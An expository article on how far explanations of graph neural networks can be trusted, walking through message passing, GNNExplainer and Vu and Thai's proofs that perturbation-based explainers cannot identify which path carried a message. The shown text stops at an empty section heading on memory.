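# How far explanations of graph neural networks can be trusted

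## What a graph neural network computes and what it means to explain a prediction

A graph neural network (GNN) makes predictions from a graph, which is a set of nodes and the edges that join them. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. In a social network, they are people and friendships, and in a road system, they are sensors and the stretches of road between them. Researchers train GNNs to predict whether a molecule is toxic, whether an account is fraudulent or how fast traffic will move an hour from now. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) surveys twelve fields of use and treats GNNs as the default choice wherever data are relational.

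A graph neural network (GNN) outputs a prediction without the reasons for it. Methods called explainers try to supply the reasons by reporting which nodes, edges or features the prediction depended on. They often identify parts that matter, but Minh Vu and My Thai, computer scientists at the University of Florida, proved that whole classes of explainer cannot identify which route through the network carried the information. How far an explanation can be trusted depends on the arithmetic inside the GNN and on which of several questions the explanation is meant to answer.

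### Message passing

Every node $v$ starts with a list of numbers, its features, written $x_v$. For an atom they might encode the element and the charge; for a bank account, its age and balance. The GNN takes these features as the node's first state, $h_v^{(0)} = x_v$, and then revises the states of all nodes together, one layer at a time. Layer $l$ has three steps:

$$m_{u\to v}^{(l)} = \mathrm{MSG}\left(h_u^{(l-1)},\, h_v^{(l-1)},\, e_{uv}\right)$$

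$$a_v^{(l)} = \mathrm{AGG}\left(\{m_{u\to v}^{(l)} : u \in N(v)\}\right)$$

$$h_v^{(l)} = \mathrm{UPDATE}\left(h_v^{(l-1)},\, a_v^{(l)}\right)$$

In the message step, each neighbour $u$ of node $v$ sends a message computed from the two nodes' current states and any features $e_{uv}$ of the edge between them, such as bond type. The aggregate step combines the messages from all of $v$'s neighbours, the set $N(v)$. The update step merges the result with $v$'s previous state. After the last layer, a readout function turns a node's final state into a prediction about that node, or pools the final states of all nodes into a prediction about the whole graph.

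MSG and UPDATE typically contain the weights that training adjusts, and the GNN applies the same weights at every node. AGG has to give the same result whatever order the neighbours come in, so designers mostly use a sum, a mean or a maximum. The choice affects explanation, since a maximum discards every message except the largest. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) gave the scheme its general form and recast at least eight existing models as versions of it.

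### Three nodes and two layers

A small example of how the formulas work has three nodes in a line, A–B–C, with one feature each: 1 for A, 2 for B and 4 for C. Each message is the sender's state, the aggregate is the sum of the messages, and the update adds that sum to the node's own state.

| Node | Input | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 + 7 = 10 |
| B | 2 | 2 + 1 + 4 = 7 | 7 + 3 + 6 = 16 |
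| C | 4 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 6 + 7 = 13 |

Suppose the network labels a node "positive" when its final score is above 8. A scores 10, so it gets the label. A has no edge to C, but C's feature still affects A's score because B combines it into its own state in layer 1 and passes that state to A in layer 2. Each layer adds one step, so in a network with $L$ layers, a node's score can depend only on nodes within $L$ steps. If a fourth node D were connected only to C, it could not affect A's score in this two-layer network.

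Unrolling the calculation gives the computation graph. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Mishne and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a graph with a separate copy of a node for each layer in which that node can still influence the prediction, and a separate copy of each edge for each layer that uses it. For the prediction at A, the final copy of A depends on the layer-1 copies of A and B, which depend on the input copies of A, B and C. The edge from B to A therefore appears twice. In layer 1 it carries B's raw feature, 2, and in layer 2 it carries 7, which already includes information from all three nodes.

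Five routes lead through this computation graph to A's final score:

| Input node | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | stays at A | stays at A | 1 |
| B | moves to A | stays at A | 2 |
| B | stays at B | moves to A | 2 |
| A | moves to B | returns to A | 1 |
| C | moves to B | moves to A | 4 |

Such a route is called a message path. The contributions add up to exactly 10 because every operation in the example is linear. He and colleagues use the same decomposition for linear GNNs of any depth. Real networks put nonlinear functions between the layers, so removing an edge can switch some neurons on or off and change what the remaining edges contribute. This makes the contributions much harder to calculate.

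An edge and its copies can affect a node's score by very different amounts. Deleting the link A–B from the input removes every copy in both directions and lowers A's score from 10 to 1. Blocking only the layer-2 copy of the edge from B to A lowers the score from 10 to 3, and blocking only the layer-1 copy lowers it to 8.

### What would count as an answer

An explanation of why the network labelled A positive could take several forms. A list of node features would rank B and C joint first, since each accounts for 4 of the 10 points in A's score. A set of edges would contain both links, because removing either one flips the label. Without B–C, for example, the score is 6. A subgraph would add the nodes those edges join. A message path would show that the largest single contribution travelled from C to B in layer 1 and from B to A in layer 2.

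These answers contain different amounts of information. Someone who knows the path also knows its nodes and edges, but someone who knows the nodes and edges does not necessarily know the path. The difference is small in the three-node line because only one two-step path leads from C to A. If a fourth node also connected C to A, knowing that C matters would not tell us which of the two intermediate nodes had passed on C's value.

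Explanations also differ in whether they are meant to preserve the prediction or change it. *GNNX-BENCH*, a comparison of perturbation-based explainers (Kosan, Verma and colleagues, 2024), defines a factual explanation as the smallest subgraph that yields the same prediction as the full graph, and a counterfactual explanation as the smallest change that yields a different one. For node A, the factual explanation contains both links. Deleting either link changes the prediction, so there are two equally good counterfactual explanations.

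### Causes in the model and causes in the world

Explaining why a network calls a molecule mutagenic is different from explaining why the molecule is mutagenic, but a highlighted subgraph can be mistaken for either explanation. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, trained a GNN on 4,337 molecules labelled by their mutagenic effect on a bacterium. Their explainer highlighted carbon rings with NH₂ and NO₂ groups, which chemists already knew to be mutagenic. This match is encouraging, but anyone with the network can test whether its output depends on an NO₂ group by removing the group from the input, while testing whether the group causes mutations requires experiments with chemicals and bacteria. A network may predict well from a feature that merely accompanies the real cause in its training data, and a correct explanation of that network would then highlight that feature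 instead of the cause.

*GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022), a framework for evaluating explainers, builds a related distinction into its tests. Users who want to explain the phenomenon look for a subgraph that reproduces the true label, while those who want to explain the model look for one that reproduces the predicted label, whether or not it is correct. Targeting the true label does not by itself identify a real-world cause, though, because the same trained GNN still evaluates every candidate subgraph. Bahi sensibly suggests treating such output in science as a hypothesis that a domain expert can test.

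Vu and Thai's results concern causes inside the model. The message path there is literally the causal path, because blocking it stops the number it carried from arriving.

### Access to the model and the families of explainer

How much an explainer can reveal about a network depends on which parts of the network it can access. With black-box access, it can use only inputs and outputs, not gradients or hidden activations, which are the states and messages inside the network (Vu and Thai, 2022, *On the Limit of Explaining Black-box Temporal Graph Neural Networks*). With white-box access, it can also use the gradients, hidden activations and weights.

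Explainers are usually classified by technique. Perturbation explainers change the input, by deleting edges or altering node features, and measure how the output changes. The simplest, occlusion, removes one edge at a time. Gradient explainers use the network's derivatives to compute how fast the output changes as a feature or an edge weight changes. Decomposition explainers start from the output score and divide it backwards, layer by layer, among the parts of the input. Surrogate explainers fit a simple, readable model that approximates the GNN on inputs close to the one being explained.

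All of these work on an already trained network. Self-explaining GNNs instead build the explanation into the prediction. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) describes them as having a detector that selects a subgraph and a classifier that predicts from that subgraph alone.

The families of explanation methods overlap. Kosan and colleagues classify GraphLIME and PGM-Explainer as surrogate methods, while Vu and Thai count both as perturbation methods. Both labels are defensible, because these methods fit a simple model to the GNN's responses to changed inputs. What an explainer can discover depends more on the evidence it collects than on how it then uses that evidence.

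### GNNExplainer

GNNExplainer, the method that Ying and colleagues introduced, is among the earliest explainers designed for GNNs and one of the most influential, and most of the later evidence concerns it. It looks for a small subgraph $G_S$ of a node's computation graph, with features $X_S$, that tells as much as possible about the prediction $Y$. The formal goal is to maximise the mutual information

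$$MI(Y, (G_S, X_S)) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S,\, X = X_S)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The trained network is fixed, so $H(Y)$ is a constant. The task reduces to finding the subgraph that leaves the network least uncertain when it sees nothing else.

Trying every subgraph is impractical because the number of subgraphs grows exponentially with the number of edges. Ying and colleagues instead replace the yes-or-no choice for each edge with a soft mask. Each edge $(u,v)$ gets a weight $\omega_{uv} = \sigma(M_{uv})$, where $M_{uv}$ is an adjustable number and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps it to the range from 0 to 1. A weight of 0 removes the edge, and a weight of 1 keeps it at full strength. The mathematical justification for this relaxation assumes convexity, which neural networks do not have. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this but report that the method still tends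 to find good explanations in practice.

For the question "why did the model predict this class?" they swap the entropy for a cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the masked network gives to the original prediction $\hat y$. With the two penalties that most implementations add, in the form that He and colleagues write out, the explainer solves

$$\min_{\Omega}\; -\log P_\Phi\left(\hat y \mid A_c \odot \Omega,\, X_c\right) + \alpha \sum_{(u,v)} \omega_{uv} + \beta H(\Omega)$$

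$$H(\Omega) = -\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(u,v)} \left[\omega_{uv}\log\omega_{uv} + (1-\omega_{uv})\log(1-\omega_{uv})\right]$$

Here $\Phi$ is the trained GNN, $A_c$ is the table of edges in the node's computation graph, $X_c$ is the corresponding features, $\Omega$ is the table of mask weights, and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The cross-entropy term is low when the masked graph still gives the original prediction. The size penalty, with strength $\alpha$, grows as the mask keeps more edges. The entropy penalty, with strength $\beta$, is largest when a weight is one half and zero when it is 0 or 1, so it pushes the weights towards 0 or 1. Gradient descent adjusts the numbers $M_{uv}$, for 100 to 300 iterations in the original experiments.

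In the three-node example, if the link A–B has weight $a$ and the link B–C has weight $b$, A's score becomes $1 + 4a + a^2 + 4ab$. We set the probability of "positive" to $\sigma(\text{score} - 8)$.

| $a$ (A–B) | $b$ (B–C) | A's score | Probability of "positive" | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 0.12 | 2.13 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | below 0.001 | 7.00 |

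The original experiments set $\alpha$ to 0.005. At that value, shutting B–C lowers the size penalty by 0.005 but raises the cross-entropy by 2.00, so both links stay. Leaving B–C half open would also add an entropy penalty of about 0.35 times $\beta$. A far larger $\alpha$ would remove B–C from the explanation even though the label depends on it, so the result partly reflects the settings.

The score has a squared term because both layers use the link A–B. GNNExplainer gives that link one weight, which scales all of its copies. Ying and colleagues describe finding important "pathways", but their mask has one entry for each pair of nodes and does not distinguish between layers. The mask can therefore show that A–B matters a great deal, but not that most of its effect came from the layer-2 copy.

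A second mask selects node features. To remove a feature, GNNExplainer replaces it with values drawn from the data rather than setting it to zero, because zero may itself be informative. It keeps the features whose replacement hurts the prediction.

Finally, a threshold turns the soft mask into a plain subgraph, and the user decides roughly how large it should be. In tests with a known answer, Ying and colleagues matched the size to the correct answer, and on real data they set it to 10. Amara and colleagues remark that no size is inherently good, because an explanation that is too small omits something the prediction depends on, and one that is too large includes edges that don't affect the prediction.

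Vu and Thai give GNNExplainer its usual label of black-box method, which fits in that the method never inspects the network's hidden messages. However, it trains its mask by gradient descent, which requires derivatives of the network's output. These derivatives measure how the output responds to small changes in the edge weights, so anyone able to feed the network slightly weakened edges could estimate them from outputs alone.

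### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

One measure of a good explanation is faithfulness, or how well it reflects what the model used. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for GNN explanations, tests this by checking whether the explanation alone can reproduce the model's behaviour. Azzolin and colleagues give a stricter definition, under which a strictly faithful explanation must be both strictly sufficient and strictly necessary. An explanation is strictly sufficient if no change to the rest of the graph alters the model's output, and strictly necessary if every change to the explanation does alter it.

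Plausibility is how well an explanation matches the one people expect. The benchmark compares explanations with human rationales. In artificial datasets, the expected explanation is usually the pattern the designers planted.

Plausibility and faithfulness can diverge in either direction. Suppose a sociologist expects A's label to depend on A's only direct friend, B. An explanation consisting of the link A–B would look right to the sociologist but would be unfaithful, because the network's prediction changes when C is removed. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), which compares many pairings of model and explainer, reports the opposite case on STARS, an artificial dataset where the expected explanations are star-shaped subgraphs. Some explanations were far from the expected stars and so scored low on plausibility, yet apparently helped the model identify the class better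 than closer matches did.

Faithfulness in this sense concerns only inputs and outputs, so an explanation can identify exactly the nodes and edges whose alteration changes the prediction without establishing the order of events inside the network. This limit matters when interpreting the explainers' record, which is good in many ways. In tests by Ying and colleagues on artificial graphs with planted patterns, such as five-node "houses" attached to a random network, GNNExplainer beat the alternatives by 17.1% on average in explanation accuracy, and by up to 43.0% on the hardest dataset. Kosan and colleagues found no method that performed best on every dataset, but still recommended GNNExplainer as one of two preferred choices for factual explanations. In *Limitations of Perturbation-based Explanation Methods for Temporal Graph Neural Networks*, Vu and Thai (2023) credit perturbation-based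 methods with "many heuristic successes" before discussing what they might miss.

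## Proof that changing node features cannot reveal the path of a message

A square has two equally short paths between opposite corners, while the three-node line had only one path between its ends. According to Vu and Thai's first theorem, explainers that change node features and observe the outputs cannot reliably determine which of the square's two paths the network used.

### How the proof works

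The argument rests on an idea from statistics. A quantity is unidentifiable when two different values of it would produce exactly the same observations, in which case collecting more observations does not help. Vu and Thai apply this idea to explanations in what they call an Unidentifiable Proof. They build two networks, $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$, that satisfy two conditions:

$$g(\Phi_1(X)) = g(\Phi_2(X)) \quad \text{for every explainer } g \text{ in the class and every allowed input } X$$

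$$I(\Phi_1(X)) \neq I(\Phi_2(X)) \quad \text{for at least one allowed input } X$$

Here $g(\Phi(X))$ is $g$'s explanation, and $I(\Phi(X))$ is the true account of how the network reached its output. The first condition holds whenever the two networks give the same outputs on all allowed inputs, because the explainer then has the same evidence for both. If its explanation matches the true account of $\Phi_1$, it is wrong about $\Phi_2$, and vice versa. Choosing at random does not solve the problem, because a random explainer gives each answer with the same probability for both networks, so it is right at most half the time for at least one of them.

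The argument holds however $g$ turns evidence into an explanation, so the result applies to any explainer that uses only the permitted evidence, including future ones.

Researchers have found similar ambiguities in other neural networks, even with full access to their internals. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls an explanation identifiable if it is the only valid one under a fixed standard of validity. The paper tests a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers tried only two candidate algorithms and found perfect implementations of both inside the same network.

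### Two networks on a square

Nodes 1, 2, 3 and 4 form a ring in that order, so nodes 1 and 3 each have nodes 2 and 4 as neighbours. Node 1 has to output the value of node 3, or 0 if that value is negative, and the other three nodes have to output 0. Nodes 1 and 3 share no edge, so the value needs two layers to reach node 1 and must pass through node 2 or node 4.

Vu and Thai wrote the proof for temporal GNNs, which run over successive time steps and carry memory from one step to the next. An appendix to their preprint removes the memory and gives a version for ordinary GNNs, which is easier to follow. In that version, each node $i$ has a running value $r_i$, which starts as its input $X_i$, and two constants, a sending gate $s_i$ and an output gate $z_i$. With the features that matter only for memory left out, the network computes

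$$m_{j\to i}^{(l)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(r_j^{(l-1)} - s_j\right)$$

$$r_i^{(l)} = \sum_{j \in N(i)} m_{j\to i}^{(l)}$$

$$Y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(r_i^{(2)} - z_i\right)$$

The function ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. A sending gate of 0 is open, so the node sends its full value. A sending gate of 10 subtracts 10 from the value before ReLU is applied, so the node sends nothing unless its value exceeds 10. These nodes replace their old value with the sum of the messages they have just received, whereas the nodes in the three-node line add incoming messages to their old value.

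The two networks differ only in whether node 2 or node 4 has the closed gate. The node-2 model sends node 3's value through node 2, and the node-4 model sends it through node 4.

| Node | Sending gate, node-2 model | Sending gate, node-4 model | Output gate, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

These gates vary from node to node, whereas a GNN normally applies the same weights at every node. As Xu, Tao and Tan (2026) explain in *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks*, message passing treats symmetric nodes with matching features identically, so in a standard GNN the gates would have to come from fixed node features that the explainer does not change.

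### Every message, with node 3 at 5

Suppose the inputs at nodes 1 to 4 are 1, 2, 5 and 3. Each edge carries a message in both directions in each layer:

| Message | Node-2 model, layer 1 | Node-2 model, layer 2 | Node-4 model, layer 1 | Node-4 model, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to 1 | 2 | **5** | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 to 2 | **5** | 2 | **5** | 3 |
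| 3 to 4 | **5** | 2 | **5** | 3 |
| 4 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | **5** |
| 4 to 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

In layer 1, node 3 sends 5 to its two neighbours, nodes 2 and 4. Node 1 sends them nothing because its gate is closed, so in both models nodes 2 and 4 hold 5 after layer 1. The models differ in layer 2. In the node-2 model, node 2 sends its 5 to node 1, while node 4 computes 5 − 10 = −5, which ReLU turns into 0. In the node-4 model, node 4 sends the 5 and node 2 sends 0.

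Adding up the messages that arrive at each node gives the running values and the outputs:

| Node | Input | Node-2 model, after layers 1 and 2 | Node-4 model, after layers 1 and 2 | Output, both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2, then 5 | 3, then 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 5, then 2 | 5, then 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 2, then 5 | 3, then 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 5, then 2 | 5, then 3 | 0 |

If an explainer raises node 3's feature from 5 to 8, node 1's output rises to 8 in both models. Raising node 2's feature from 2 to 9 changes neither model's outputs. In the node-2 model, the 9 reaches node 1 in layer 1, but node 1's closed gate stops it from going any further, and the layer-2 message from node 2 overwrites it. For all inputs up to 10, both models output node 3's value at node 1 and 0 elsewhere, so an explainer cannot tell them apart by changing features within that range.

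Gradients with respect to the node features can't distinguish the two networks either, since two functions that agree throughout a region have the same derivatives inside it. Deleting an edge can. Without the edge between nodes 1 and 2, node 1 outputs 0 in the node-2 model but still outputs 5 in the node-4 model. Vu and Thai's second theorem, on deleted edges, therefore needs a different pair of networks.

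The temporal version of the task asks node 1 for the largest value that node 3 has had so far. Node 1 stores its previous output $H$ and combines it with the newly received value $r$:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(r + H + |r - H|\right) = \max(r, H)$$

The network computes the absolute value $|r-H|$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(r-H) + \mathrm{ReLU}(H-r)$. If node 3 has the value 5 in the first time step and 3 in the second, node 1 computes (3 + 5 + 2)/2 = 5 and so still outputs the earlier maximum. The stored value stays at node 1 and is never part of a message, so adding it does not reveal which path the network used.

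### The transparent model

The messages clearly show that the two networks work differently. But to prove that an explainer is wrong about one of them, Vu and Thai need a correct answer in a form that an explainer could return. They use a Bayesian network, which they call the transparent model.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with no cycles. Its missing arrows show which variables are independent, either outright or once the values of certain others are known. For example, if rain makes a street wet and a wet street is slippery, the diagram has arrows from rain to wet and from wet to slippery, but none from rain to slippery. This means that someone who already knows whether the street is wet learns nothing more about whether it is slippery by finding out whether it rained.

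Vu and Thai give each node $i$ of the square one variable, $V_i$, which stands for the node's output and all the messages it sends. These variables change with the inputs. A Bayesian network over them is the transparent model if every independence it implies holds for the actual messages and it is minimal, meaning that it has no unnecessary arrows.

Without the minimality requirement, a diagram with every possible connection would qualify, even though it is useless. Hodari and Gutmann (2025) point out in *Notes (Expressive Power)*, a summary for a probabilistic modelling course, that such a diagram implies no independences, so it cannot imply a false one. In a minimal diagram, removing any arrow would introduce a false independence.

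An arbitrary network may have no faithful description in so simple a form. Vu and Thai call the assumption that one exists the Existence assumption, and they satisfy it by constructing networks whose messages they can trace completely. For the node-2 model with inputs up to 10, the tracing goes as follows:

- Node 4 sends 0 and outputs 0 whatever the inputs are. Its variable is constant, so it needs no arrows.
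- Node 2 sends its own value in layer 1 and node 3's value in layer 2. Node 3 sends its own value in layer 1 and node 2's value in layer 2. Their variables depend on each other, so the diagram must link them.
- Node 1 sends nothing, but its output equals node 3's value, so some path must link $V_3$ to $V_1$.

Vu and Thai draw this as a chain joining $V_3$ to $V_2$ and $V_2$ to $V_1$. The temporal version adds an arrow from node 1's variable at one time step to its variable at the next. In the diagram for the node-4 model, nodes 2 and 4 swap places.

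More than one diagram can sometimes meet the two requirements, although Vu and Thai speak of "the" transparent model. Hodari and Gutmann's recipe for building a minimal diagram starts from a chosen ordering of the variables, and a different ordering can give different arrows. In the square, the messages of node 2 and those of node 3 contain the same two values, so either variable is enough to determine node 1's output. A diagram that joined $V_3$ directly to $V_1$, and $V_2$ only to $V_3$, would therefore also meet both requirements. The chain through $V_2$ is preferable because messages travel only along edges, and nodes 1 and 3 share no edge.

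The proof holds despite this ambiguity because the correct answers for the two models differ whichever ordering one chooses. In every minimal diagram of the node-2 model, $V_4$ stands alone and $V_2$ does not, whereas in every minimal diagram of the node-4 model, $V_2$ stands alone and $V_4$ does not.

### The theorem

Let $P$ be the complete set of responses that an explainer could collect by changing node features, with no feature above a bound $K$:

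$$P = \{(X, A, \Phi(X, A)) : X_i \le K \text{ for every node } i\}$$

The adjacency matrix $A$ stays fixed. Vu and Thai prove in Theorem 1 that, for any $K > 0$ and any algorithm $g$ that takes $P$ as its input, there is a temporal GNN $\Phi$ that has a transparent model for all inputs in $P$, but $g$ cannot determine that model.

The proof now takes four steps.

1. Set every closed gate in the two networks to $K$.
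2. Check that no running value exceeds $K$. Nodes 1 and 3 each have one open neighbour, which is node 2 in one model and node 4 in the other. The only open neighbour of nodes 2 and 4 is node 3. As long as the closed gates hold, no node ever adds two non-zero messages together, so values that start at or below $K$ stay there and the closed gates do hold. Both networks then perform the task correctly, and their response sets are identical.
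3. Give the response set to $g$. Because the set is the same for both networks, $g$ returns the same answer for both.
4. Compare that answer with the two transparent models. They differ, so the answer is wrong for at least one of the networks. Let that network be $\Phi$.

The algorithm in the theorem receives every response up to $K$, while a real explainer receives only the responses to the inputs it has tried. More queries within the same range would therefore not help an explainer that fails on the square.

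The theorem chooses the networks after the explainer's range is fixed. If an explainer extends its range from 10 to 1,000, the theorem gives another pair of networks with gates at 1,000. Vu and Thai add that in practice the bound results from training and can be arbitrarily large, while explainers often give little weight to large changes because they are meant to describe the network's behaviour near the original input.

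### What the bound does

It would be natural to assume that the bound is there to keep node 1's output the same in both networks. The formulas show that this output agrees for inputs of any size. Nodes 2 and 4 have the same neighbours, nodes 1 and 3, whose gates are the same in both networks. After layer 1, nodes 2 and 4 therefore hold the same value, $q$, and $q$ is also the same in both networks. Node 1 then outputs

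$$\mathrm{ReLU}(q) + \mathrm{ReLU}(q - K)$$

where the first term comes from whichever of nodes 2 and 4 is open and the second from the closed one. Swapping the gates swaps the terms and leaves the sum unchanged. With $K = 10$, node 3 at 12 and the other nodes at 0, node 1 receives 12 from node 2 and 2 from node 4 in the node-2 model, and the reverse in the node-4 model. It outputs 14 in both. That is the wrong answer to the task, but it is the same wrong answer. The agreement extends to the temporal version, because the stored values never enter the messages.

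Without the bound, a closed node can still pass on part of the value. In the example with node 3 set to 12, the node that should send nothing passes on 2 of the 14 units, so more than one node carries the value.

The response set also includes the outputs of nodes 2 and 4, where keeping every input at or below $K$ hides another difference between the models. Suppose node 2 is at 12 and the others are at 0. In the node-2 model, node 2 sends 12 to nodes 1 and 3. In layer 2, node 3 sends the 12 back and node 1's gate lets through a value of 2, so node 2 receives 14 and outputs 14 − 10 = 4. In the node-4 model, node 2's gate lets through only a value of 2. Node 3 sends that value back, node 1 sends nothing, and node 2 outputs 0.

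An explainer could therefore tell this particular pair apart by testing inputs above 10 and comparing the outputs of all four nodes. It could not do so at any input size if it used only the output of node 1, the node whose prediction it was explaining.

### What an explainer would report

The theorem applies to Vu and Thai's own earlier explainer. *PGM-Explainer* (Vu and Thai, 2020) replaced the features of randomly chosen nodes with the average over all nodes and recorded which predictions changed significantly. An average cannot exceed the largest original value, so the altered input stays within the bound whenever the original input does.

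The inputs on the square are 1, 2, 5 and 3, and their average is 2.75. Replacing node 3's feature with this average lowers node 1's output from 5 to 2.75 in both models, and replacing any other feature leaves it at 5. PGM-Explainer also records changes in the predictions at neighbouring nodes, but here those outputs are always 0, so both models produce the same data.

PGM-Explainer then fits a Bayesian network to the data. Vu and Thai chose this form because, unlike a list of separate scores, it can show that one feature matters only when another has a certain value. The transparent model is also a Bayesian network, but its variables are messages, while PGM-Explainer's variables record which features and predictions changed. A more expressive explanation cannot supply the missing data about messages.

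*Zorro* (Funke, Khosla and colleagues, 2021), a second explainer of this kind, searches for a small set of nodes and features that preserves the predicted class when everything outside the set takes random values. If node 1's class depends on its output and the random values stay at or below 10, fixing node 3 alone preserves the class every time in both models, so Zorro would not need to add node 2 or node 4. Its answer would correctly identify the input that matters but omit the node that carried the value.

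According to Vu and Thai, any explainer that changes only node features must treat the contributions of nodes 2 and 4 as equal, so it includes both nodes or neither. Only one of them carried the message, so including both gives a false positive and including neither gives a false negative. Vu and Thai also report that GNNExplainer makes errors of this kind on a six-node ring.

An explainer is guaranteed to treat nodes 2 and 4 equally only if its output doesn't depend on how the nodes are numbered. Swapping the two nodes leaves the response set unchanged, so such an explainer cannot favor either one. An explainer that breaks ties by number might always choose node 2. Its explanation would be correct for the node-2 model, but for the node-4 model it would wrongly include node 2 and omit node 4.

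Ties of this sort also occur in ordinary molecules. Xu and colleagues examined 25 molecules from the MUTAG dataset that each contain two interchangeable nitro groups. Integrated Gradients, a gradient explainer, gave the two groups exactly equal total scores in every molecule. But in 6 of the 25 molecules, the ten highest-scoring edges included only one of the groups, and which one depended on the order in which the computer stored the edges. Software that keeps every edge above a threshold, as the original GNNExplainer code does, would keep both edges in a tie.

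Unequal scores do not prove a real difference either. GNNExplainer, which finds its mask by optimisation, gave two equivalent groups in one molecule scores of 3.515 and 1.198, even though the network's outputs on the two corresponding subgraphs were identical. In the molecules, the two groups are interchangeable to the network, whereas in the square only one of the two middle nodes carries the value.

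Equal scores for nodes 2 and 4 would be correct for a third network, in which both nodes have open gates, the second layer halves every message, and node 1's sending gate is 20. Node 1 then receives 2.5 from each side and outputs 5. For all inputs up to 10, this network gives the same outputs as the other two. An explainer that uses only those outputs therefore cannot determine whether the value came through node 2, node 4 or both.

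*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on false discoveries in the field, calls the general problem underspecification, meaning that several explanations fit the same inputs and outputs. As one remedy, it suggests restricting which explanations are allowed, for example to minimal ones. On the square, that rule might exclude the network that uses both routes, but the node-2 and node-4 accounts are mirror images with the same number of arrows. Choosing between them requires other evidence, such as the layer-2 message from node 2 to node 1, which is 5 in one model and 0 in the other.

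## Proofs for deleted edges and stored memory, and how far the proofs reach

Deleting an edge distinguishes the two networks on the square, so Vu and Thai needed different networks for explainers that delete edges, and a third set for explainers that both delete edges and change features. Theorem 2 concerns a node whose value is compared but not selected. Theorem 3 concerns where a temporal GNN stores its memory.

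### A comparison that node 3 loses

Nodes 1, 2 and 3 form a line in that order. At node 1, the two-source model outputs the larger of the values at nodes 2 and 3, and the one-source model outputs node 2's value. Both use the same messages and gates as the square. In both models, node 1's sending gate is closed and node 2's is open. Node 3's is open only in the two-source model. Node 1 stores what arrives in layer 1, compares it with what arrives in layer 2, and outputs the larger number. Nodes 2 and 3 output 0.

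Suppose node 2 has the value 7 and node 3 has the value 4. In layer 1, node 2 sends 7 to node 1, and in the two-source model node 3 also sends 4 to node 2. Node 2 passes the 4 on to node 1 in layer 2, but node 1 keeps the 7 because it is larger. In the one-source model, node 1 receives nothing after the 7.

| Links deleted | Arrivals at node 1, two-source model | Output | Arrivals at node 1, one-source model | Output |
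|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7, then 4 | 7 | 7, then 0 | 7 |
| 2–3 | 7, then 0 | 7 | 7, then 0 | 7 |
| 1–2 | 0, then 0 | 0 | 0, then 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0, then 0 | 0 | 0, then 0 | 0 |

The two models give the same output in every row. An explainer that scores each link by the effect of deleting it gives link 1–2 a score of 7 and link 2–3 a score of 0 in both models.

The published formula for node 1's output needs a repair before this works. Vu and Thai intend it to return the largest of three numbers, which are the two arrivals and the value stored from earlier time steps. For numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ it computes

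$$\tau = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(a + b + c + |a-b| + |a-c| + |b-c|\right)$$

The three gaps add up to twice the distance between the largest number and the smallest. The result is therefore the maximum plus a third of the gap between the other two numbers. With 7, 4 and 0, the two-source model would output 25/3, or about 8.33, while the one-source model, with 7, 0 and 0, would output 7. A single query would tell them apart. Two nested two-way maxima, of the kind that node 1 computes in the temporal version of the square, remove the error:

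$$\max(a,b,c) = \max(\max(a,b),\,c)$$

This requires one more ReLU step. In an ordinary GNN the stored value is always 0, so a single two-way maximum of the arrivals is enough. The table is based on the repaired formula, under which the theorem holds.

Theorem 2 gives the explainer the complete set of responses to edge deletion for one fixed set of features:

$$P = \{(X, \bar A, \Phi(X, \bar A)) : \bar A \text{ is } A \text{ with no edges or some edges removed}\}$$

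No feature exceeds $K$, the gates are set to $K$, and node 2's value is larger than node 3's. For any $K > 0$ and any algorithm that reads $P$, there is a network whose transparent model the algorithm cannot determine. As in the proof for the square, two networks give identical responses but have different correct answers. The two-source model's diagram joins $V_3$ to $V_2$ and $V_2$ to $V_1$. In the one-source model, node 3 sends nothing and its variable is joined to no other.

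It is debatable whether an explainer that leaves out node 3 has made a mistake. Vu and Thai count it as one, because the message that node 2 sends in layer 2 is node 3's value even when that value is the smaller of the two. But the output would still have been 7 without node 3, so an explanation of this one prediction could reasonably omit it. The omission matters to someone who uses the explanation to anticipate the next prediction. If node 3's value rises to 9, the two-source model outputs 9, while the one-source model still outputs 7.

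The same thing happens in ordinary GNNs that aggregate with a maximum, where a deletion test misses every neighbour except the one with the largest value. Ties make this worse. If nodes 2 and 3 both held 7, deleting the link 2–3 would change nothing, although node 3's value alone would have produced the same output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination, meaning that several causes are each sufficient for the result, and recommends more targeted interventions. On the line, lowering node 2's feature is enough to reveal node 3's influence, because node 3's value then becomes the maximum, but Theorem 2 rules out that step.

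### Where the memory sits

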